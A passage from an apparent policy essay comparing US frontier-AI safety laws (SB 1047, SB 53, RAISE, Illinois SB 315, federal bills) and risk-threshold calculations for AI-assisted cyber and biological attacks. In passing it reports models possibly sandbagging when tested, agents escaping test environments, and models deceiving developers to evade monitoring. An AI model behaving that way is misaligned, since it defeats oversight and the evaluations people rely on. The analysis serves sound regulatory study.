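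Covering companies according to their spending or revenue would do little about ESM3. At Heim and Koessler's price, a small firm can train a biology model for well under a million dollars, and the firm would probably fall below any limit that spared ordinary start-ups. Such a test could also cover a supermarket chain that has enormous revenue but trains only a chatbot for recommending recipes. Legislators can avoid this second error by testing both the company and its models, as California did in SB 53, which kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserved some duties for developers with large revenues.

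## From a ban on release to a duty to disclose in American law

SB 53 also demands much less of the developers it covers than SB 1047, which would have banned risky releases. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish how it handles catastrophic risks, and lets the company decide whether to release a model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but its bills from late 2026 would again let the government block a model.

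### The duties and penalties in SB 1047

The most detailed duty that applied before training was to write a safety and security protocol. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required the protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The protocol had to describe the tests, how they dealt with changes other people might later make to the model, and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of it, publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

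The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company had come to rely on the model, for example, switching it off might have caused the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent.

The ban on release also covered use inside the company. A developer could train and test a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but could not use it for other purposes, such as writing software for the next model.

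Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours if it had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had suffered harm. Such incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on the model, and behaviour that no user had asked for.

The penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, or 30 percent for later violations, applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a single injury could have been enough. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages, which had no fixed maximum.

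By contrast, companies that rent out computing clusters could have faced penalties under the bill even if no harm followed. They could have owed up to $50,000 for a first failure to identify customers properly and up to $10 million for a group of related violations.

### Penalties before or after a disaster

Until August 2024, the bill would have let the Attorney General seek penalties from developers for any violation, even one that caused no harm. Anthropic objected in a letter to Wiener on 23 July and offered to support the bill if he amended it. Anthropic thought that methods for preventing AI catastrophes were too new for the state to prescribe. It argued that companies should design their own safety plans and be held responsible for the results. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe happened, a court would consider how good the company's plan had been. The state would act before any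 harm only in a few cases, such as when a company had no plan, lied about its plan or created an imminent danger of catastrophe.

The reasoning is that an official who judges a safety plan before anything has gone wrong can only compare it with other untested plans, and may make a company spend money on the wrong precautions. A company that expects to pay for any disaster it causes has its own reason to find precautions that work, and it knows its models better than the state does.

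This fails when the loss exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose danger A, the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $50 billion, comes from a developer worth $5 billion. The developer can lose only $5 billion, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year, while society's is $5 million. It would refuse to spend $3 million a year to remove the danger, although the negligence formula requires it to. The bill's penalties would hardly have changed this, since a $10 million penalty that the developer has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of paying costs it $1,000 a year on average. Mandatory insurance could help, but SB 1047's final text did not require it.

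Wiener accepted much of Anthropic's argument. The August amendments limited penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also removed criminal liability for false certifications and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to oversee developers. The same amendments replaced the standard of reasonable assurance with reasonable care.

Under the amendments, the Attorney General could still ask a court for an order against any violation before it caused harm. For example, the state could have sued to stop a developer from releasing a model it hadn't tested. The amendments removed the power to fine companies for poor paperwork but kept this power to act early, which matters most against a very large disaster.

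On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill, which would have regulated his company. He said the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but he was not certain of this and still found parts of it worrying or ambiguous.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. He added that companies could not escape the bill by leaving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. He said he would prefer a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and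 William Saunders, complained that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed.

Wiener's answer works well against the threat to leave California, but less well against the worry that fifty states might each require a different protocol for the same model. Neither side's argument about federal law addresses whether government at any level should act before harm occurs or after.

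### The fears of open-weight developers

Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that programmers would avoid building on models that someone else might have to shut down. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, wanted the law to regulate harmful applications rather than the underlying technology.

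The shutdown problem was easier to fix. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only copies that developers controlled. He also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which protected start-ups that spent less than that adapting an open model. Supporters pointed out that the largest companies had already promised governments that they would test their models for severe risks.

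Misuse was a harder problem. A company that has published a model's weights cannot add filters later, and other people can cheaply remove existing ones. A careful developer would therefore have had to take all its precautions before release and assume that altered copies would circulate.

SB 1047's final wording left it unclear how far a developer was responsible for altered copies of its model. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy altered for a few dollars was arguably neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. But the developer still had to assess the risks of later modifications in its safety protocol, and a court might have found that the original release had materially enabled any harm the altered copy caused.

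The bill would therefore have made little difference to an open model with no dangerous abilities, but it might have prevented the publication of one that could help build a weapon once its filters were removed. Supporters could defend this on the grounds that publication is irreversible. Open-weight developers could answer that they would have to decide before anyone knew how dangerous the model was, and that excessive caution would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

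### SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk

After the veto, the main state bills of 2025 put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which attributes this shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047. California's bill, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026).

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

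- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition was broader in some ways during the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, gives a threshold of 100 people. The harm could then also come from a "scheme, or course of conduct", and it was enough for a model to assist in a cyberattack. The committee's second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, describes a threshold of 50 people, a single incident, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight.

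Lowering the number of people widened the definition, while the other two changes narrowed it. For example, a model might help thieves in forty separate attacks that cost $30 million each. The total is $1.2 billion, so the July wording could have covered them as one scheme. Under the final wording, a prosecutor would have to show that the attacks were a single incident and that no human was meaningfully supervising the model.

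The two cases used earlier to test SB 1047 would be classified differently under SB 53. The $900 million blackout, a critical harm under SB 1047, is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the damage is below $1 billion and people directed the attack. The radiological bomb in an empty port did not meet SB 1047's weapons clause but would probably qualify under SB 53 if a model had given expert-level help, because SB 53 also counts property damage from weapons. SB 53's dollar threshold is higher than SB 1047's, but its threshold for deaths is clearer.

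### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment. It must send summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

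A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The July amendments had set the figure at $100 million. Developers below that threshold that have trained a large enough model must only publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product on sale could therefore train a model as powerful as any on the market without publishing a framework.

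The law does not set standards for the frameworks. According to the committee's July analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The July version of the bill also required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. The September analysis no longer lists the duty to give reasons.

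SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promises not to release a model before outside experts have tested it for biological risks, but releases it without that testing, the state can seek a penalty. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But the maximum penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

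The rules on incidents changed in the same direction. The July text would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The September text covers unauthorised access and loss of control only if they result in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Even if there is no injury or damage, they must report a model that deceives them to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception demonstrably increases catastrophic risk.

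The theft of a leading model's weights would thus not be a reportable incident until somebody got hurt, whereas SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. It is also not clear that the escapes of agents from their test environments in 2026 would qualify. Nobody is known to have been killed or injured in those incidents, so a report would be mandatory only if the agents had deceived their developers in the way the law describes. It makes sense to wait for harm before imposing a penalty, but waiting for harm before requiring a report defeats much of the report's purpose as a warning.

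Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic supported the final bill, while Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. This version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

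Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version replaced the ban on release with disclosure duties like California's and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. According to CSIS, New York also lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, added loss of control to the list of dangers and adopted California's test of $500 million in revenue. It removed a separate rule for "distilled" models, which are cheaper models that learn from a larger one's answers. The legislature had apparently written that rule with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind.

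New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days. But unlike California, it dropped whistleblower protections. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, because such protections impose little burden and can give early warning of danger.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports. Its definitions are nearly the same as those in the other two laws, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An auditor can discover that a company is not following its own framework. This is valuable because outsiders otherwise have to take the company's word for it, but an audit does not strengthen a weak framework.

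MultiState also reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". In 2024, OpenAI had argued that regulating frontier AI was a job for the federal government. The duties had since become much lighter, which makes the change easier to understand, and much of the complaint about conflicting state rules no longer applies when the three laws are nearly identical.

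| | Harm threshold | Main duty | Ban on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or $500 million for some kinds of harm | Protocol, shutdown capability, tests and audits | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework | No |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Protocol and safeguards | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
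| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework, with an independent audit | No |

SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, but none of the later state laws does. According to CSIS, even the most safety-minded negotiators of the EU AI Act had never considered such a requirement. SB 1047 was thus unusually strict by international as well as American standards.

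### The federal proposals of summer 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which borrowed the state laws' approach. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks covering risks to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Penalties could have reached $1 million per day, so a month-long violation could have cost a company about thirty times SB 53's maximum.

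In exchange, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

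On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill keeps the thresholds of 50 people, $1 billion and a single incident. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the assistance that counts, so an attack that people direct can qualify, as it could under SB 1047. It also treats loss of control or stolen weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured.

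The bill has three levels of duty, depending on a developer's size:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model.
- Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework and undergo yearly audits.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

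The bill gives the verifier a standard that the state laws lack. Precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This is closer to an expected-value test than anything in SB 1047 or the EU AI Act.

This test is generous, however, because it compares the whole model's benefits with its whole risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $1 billion a year and carries a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $50 billion loss. The expected loss is $500 million a year, so the model passes, even if a precaution costing $20 million a year would remove the danger. The negligence formula would require that precaution because it compares the cost of each additional precaution with the expected loss it would prevent.

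According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could act more directly in an emergency by suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day.

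The word "imminent" may limit this power less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, the definition requires a present or impending risk, even if the disaster itself is not close. A court might well require more before letting the government stop a company's work, since "imminent" ordinarily means that something is about to happen.

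This version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, including transparency, audits and incident reports. It would have let officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending without a new law, but not lower them.

### The power to block models

Senate negotiators were discussing a stricter bill that summer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic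 Risks* (2026).

The Senate draft, which combined a duty of care with a power to block, was close to SB 1047 in design, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. Nobody had published its text, so it is unclear how the senators would have defined a catastrophe or how likely one would have had to be. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

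In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this was too weak and also objected that the outside evaluators would not have needed a licence.

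The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill both relied on imminent danger, but they differed on whether a model stays in use during a dispute. If a dispute takes three weeks, the FRONTIER Act would let the government keep the model switched off throughout, while Anthropic's bill would keep it in use until the government has persuaded a judge. A developer could lose three weeks of business if the order is mistaken, but people could die if a necessary order is delayed. That is a reason to let the government act first when it has credible evidence, with a quick hearing afterwards. It is less persuasive if officials might use the power against companies they dislike, because requiring a court's approval in advance helps prevent such abuse.

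The federal government already had some control over models under other laws. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government did not need to estimate deaths or damage to do this.

By 4 December, Congress had three main bills to choose from, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

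Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. It would also let the government limit how quickly a developer's models improve, or require that humans keep overseeing AI research. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

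None of these proposals has become law. The original H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. As of December 2026, the binding American rules that explicitly cover catastrophes are still the state disclosure laws.

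### Whether a disclosure duty is still precautionary

SB 53 applies before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. In that respect it is more precautionary than SB 1047's ban on release, which applied only when there was an unreasonable risk. SB 53 fits Manson's three-part scheme well: the damage condition is a catastrophe, the knowledge condition requires almost no evidence, and the remedy is to publish information. SB 53 also fits the Rio Declaration's call for cost-effective measures, since a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to write a report.

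But disclosure improves the worst case only if it leads somebody to act differently. Under maximin, only the worst outcome matters. If a developer publishes its framework and then releases a model that causes a catastrophe, that outcome is the same as it would have been without the law, plus the cost of the report.

Expected value gives a better justification. Suppose danger A has a yearly probability of either 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and there is a 3 percent chance that the higher figure is right. The expected loss is then about $15 million a year, so a regulator would not pay $20 million to remove the danger. If the regulator could find out which figure was right, it would buy the precaution only when it was needed. That would save about $14.4 million a year on average:

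3% × ($500 million − $20 million) = $14.4 million

If a disclosure rule costs $1 million a year and has a 1 in 10 chance of revealing the answer, it is worth $1.44 million, more than it costs. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still see the appeal of such a rule, because information is most valuable when people are unsure what to do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build up the information that later policy will need.

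The calculation assumes, however, that the regulator can require the precaution once it learns the answer. Under SB 53, California cannot order a developer to take it. If a company reports that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and its framework allows the release, the state has to rely on other laws or pass a new one. Customers and insurers might react, and victims could use the report as evidence of negligence. These responses may be too slow for a model already on the market, and the negligence suit would come after the disaster.

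AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty of care, which lets courts take new knowledge into account, or an emergency power to stop a release.

How much the laws add also depends on what companies would have published anyway. CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. SB 53 could affect the other four, if they are large enough to be covered, because it requires companies to describe their approach publicly even if they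 do very little.

A harm threshold that is too low matters less when the duty is weaker. Under a ban, it could keep a useful model from the public, while under a disclosure rule it adds a few pages to a document. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude test should lead to a mild duty, and by the same reasoning a crude test is more acceptable when the duty is mild. Legislators could therefore have kept the $500 million figure in SB 53, or required reports of stolen weights before anyone was injured, with little added burden on developers. Instead, they weakened the duty and also narrowed parts of the definition. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrower terms to opponents' concerns and gives no separate calculation for the new figures.

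The duty to follow a published framework can also discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that fails a biological safety test, while a competitor promises only to "consider" the results. If both release a model that failed, only the first has broken the law. Illinois's audits would not change this, since an auditor can only check whether a company follows its own framework. The July FRONTIER Act would have addressed the problem by having a federal official set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

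## Checking the thresholds against estimates of expected harm

A federal official who set minimum requirements for safety frameworks would have to decide how much risk is too much, and auditors would need a way to measure that risk. SB 53 has figures for severity (50 people or $1 billion) but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Some researchers have tried to fill that gap by estimating how much harm a model would add in a year.

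### Limits on risk and tests of ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how other industries set risk thresholds, which are limits on likelihood and severity together. US aviation regulators, for example, accept at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely. British nuclear regulators call the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

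AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen. Companies that set these thresholds in 2024 seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could lead to a disaster, and much less how likely that disaster was.

Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from an acceptable level of risk and using it to set a capability threshold. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, and its analysts expect ten groups a year to attempt one with the model's help. Each attempt may then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The company estimates how good at hacking the model would have to be to give attackers a better chance than that, and sets its capability threshold at that level. Its staff can then test models for this ability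 without estimating the risk again for each one.

Koessler and colleagues argued that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because the estimates were still unreliable. AI companies also can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry, because these limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

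### The formula applied to cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues put numbers into this approach in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026). They wanted a common minimum that outsiders could check, because the companies' own thresholds differ so much. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had crossed the company's formal threshold for hacking ability, and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same hacking test that month, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

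For each type of attack, the calculation is:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each type of attack, the analyst estimates the expected harm in a world without AI and in a world with the model. The difference is the harm the model adds. The analyst then sums these differences over all types of attack.

As a baseline without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on global cybersecurity spending and on two surveys, one of British businesses and one of American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world. The FBI's figure for 2024 was only $16.6 billion, but that covers just the losses victims reported to it.

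They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, at $4 million each, or $100 billion in total. If anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they assume a tenth more attempts, of which 60 percent would succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60 percent comes from a test in which the model tried to take over a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts. The added harm across all ten types totals $67.9 billion a year.

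That figure is for a model available to the public through an API, which lets customers' software use a model on the company's servers. Anterola and colleagues adjust for other ways of releasing the model by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for public access and varies with the type of attacker when a company screens its users.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
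|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows, since $1 billion divided by $67.9 billion is 0.0147. To keep it below $500 million, the figure in SB 1047, the company would have to cut exposure to about 0.74 percent.

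An auditor could check a company against these percentages by measuring how often its identity checks let in the wrong people, how often users get around its filters, and how well it protects the weights from theft. Anterola and colleagues call the percentages audit targets and do not claim that any company's current safeguards meet them.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are their own illustrative estimates. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the exposure factors. The results also depend on the baseline. The added harm reaches $1 billion at 7.4 percent exposure if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but at only 0.74 percent if it costs $1 trillion. They therefore draw a firm conclusion only about unrestricted public access, for which the added harm exceeds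 $1 billion throughout that range.

Even this conclusion is of limited use, because a $1 billion limit can hardly separate a dangerous new model from the fairly ordinary ones that came before it. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, fifty times the limit. The limit is only 0.2 percent of the baseline, so any model that increased the harm from worldwide cybercrime by more than that would exceed it.

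The calculation ignores the help AI gives to defenders, which makes the total too high. If defensive AI halved the added harm from the most common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. But the calculation counts only extra attempts, which makes the total too low. If the model also raised the success rate of the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts from 50 to 60 percent, that row alone would grow by $20 billion.

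Anterola and colleagues make a second estimate of the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. This gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent they use, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

### Yearly totals and single incidents

SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion estimate is a worldwide total for a year. Anterola and colleagues note this difference and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. The same model can be above the threshold on one measure and below it on the other.

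Suppose criminals use one model to commit 20,000 scams a year that cost $100,000 each, which is twenty times danger B. Another model creates danger A, the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $50 billion.

| | Expected harm per year | Largest single incident | Over $1 billion a year? | Over $1 billion in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model used for scams | $2 billion | $100,000 | Yes | No |
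| Model that creates danger A | $5 million | $50 billion | No | Yes |

A yearly limit of $1 billion would cover the scams but not danger A. SB 53 would exclude the scams and would cover danger A if that danger was foreseeable and material and the harm was of a listed kind.

The inputs Anterola and colleagues chose also allow a rough answer to the question in the statute. Only two of their ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion per success. Disrupting critical infrastructure costs $3 billion, and compromising systems on a national scale costs $10 billion. Multiplying their assumptions together implies that a publicly available model would add about 0.0026 such incidents a year, or one every 380 years. The expected loss from them is about $10 million a year, roughly 1/7,000 of the headline total.

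A threshold of $500 million would also cover attacks through software suppliers, which cost exactly that much in the model. These would add about 0.35 incidents a year, or about one every three years, so halving the harm threshold would make qualifying incidents more than a hundred times as frequent.

The jump is that large partly because every attack of one type is assumed to cost the same. In reality, some attacks on suppliers would cost $50 million and others several billion. But the jump still shows that an auditor checking a single-incident threshold needs to know how costs are distributed, especially how often very large ones occur, and not just the average. The inputs here look doubtful because they imply more than one $10 billion attack a year even without AI. NotPetya cost about that much in 2017, but attacks on that scale have not happened every year.

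A law could use both measures. According to Koessler and colleagues, many safety regulators already set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once.

### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological attacks, counting casualties instead of dollars, but stopped before reaching a number. Analysts can count attempts, successes and losses for cyberattacks because criminals attack computers often. They cannot observe any of these quantities for sophisticated biological attacks, which have been too rare in modern times. Experts can offer estimates, but there is no record of attacks to check them against.

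The chance of success is especially hard to estimate because an attacker has to complete several stages, and the chances multiply. Suppose a group has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly, a 2 percent chance of producing the pathogen and a 10 percent chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance is 0.1 percent. If a model guarantees correct planning, the overall chance only doubles to 0.2 percent. If the model also raises the chance of production to 20 percent, the overall chance becomes 2 percent.

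Help with the hardest stages of an attack therefore matters most, but the evidence about it is the thinnest. Models now do so well on written questions about planning an attack that their scores no longer distinguish them. On a test of practical virology problems, leading models score around 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. But researchers have no agreed tests of how much models help with turning a pathogen into a weapon or releasing it.

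Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process, comparing the work of people who had a model's help with that of people who did not. Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 helped slightly less. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be chance. The models may also have detected that they were being tested and given less help than they could.

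The difficulty of the physical stages is little reassurance, because there may be several ways to obtain a pathogen and an attacker needs only one to work. Laboratory robots and automated DNA synthesis may also make these stages easier.

Anterola and colleagues have so far only outlined a possible biological threshold. One option is to require safeguards when experts' estimates imply that a model could double an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. They would use the 90th percentile of the simulated results, so a fairly pessimistic estimate would be enough to trigger the safeguards. But expected harm depends on the absolute increase in risk, not the ratio. Going from 1 in a billion to 2 in a billion matters far less than going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is much worse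 than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

Data is scarcest where the feared harm is greatest, which is a serious problem for regulation by expected value. Suppose an attack could kill a million people, and society was willing to tolerate an expected 50 deaths a year from it. The regulator would need to know whether the yearly chance of the attack was above or below 1 in 20,000, which existing evidence cannot show. A regulator who acted only on well-supported estimates would restrict phishing and ignore pathogens, because phishing has better statistics.

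*Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that someone has to imagine what an AI-assisted biological attack would look like before anyone can estimate its probability or the losses it would cause. Estimates of total expected harm therefore leave out any path to disaster that nobody has thought of.

### The case for requiring estimates anyway

A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same units also lets the company see whether it is spending too much on one and too little on another. And a limit on risk leaves developers free to find cheaper or better precautions.

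Experts can produce estimates if asked. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks might be over five years, giving a probability distribution for each risk they knew about. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack in detail and separates the risk before AI from the risk AI adds. Developers have been slower to commit to figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 0 percent on whether it expresses its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability.

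Asking companies for numbers creates an incentive to produce low ones. An assessor who knows the limit can usually find a plausible assumption that brings the estimate below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors, including outsiders, estimate the individual stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final result. Regulators might still have to make their own estimates to check the company's.

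A developer can also get a lower risk estimate through its choice of baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers often measure how much risk a model adds to an existing level, but they use different baselines. If three companies release equally dangerous models and each counts the other two models as part of the existing risk, all three can report that they added almost no risk.

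A duty to publish estimates would be most useful if it covered the range and the inputs as well as the final figure. The weaknesses in the cybercrime calculation are easy to find because Anterola and colleagues published every assumption, and anyone who thinks 60 percent is too high can put in 8.4 percent and see how the result changes.

### The case for fixed capability tests

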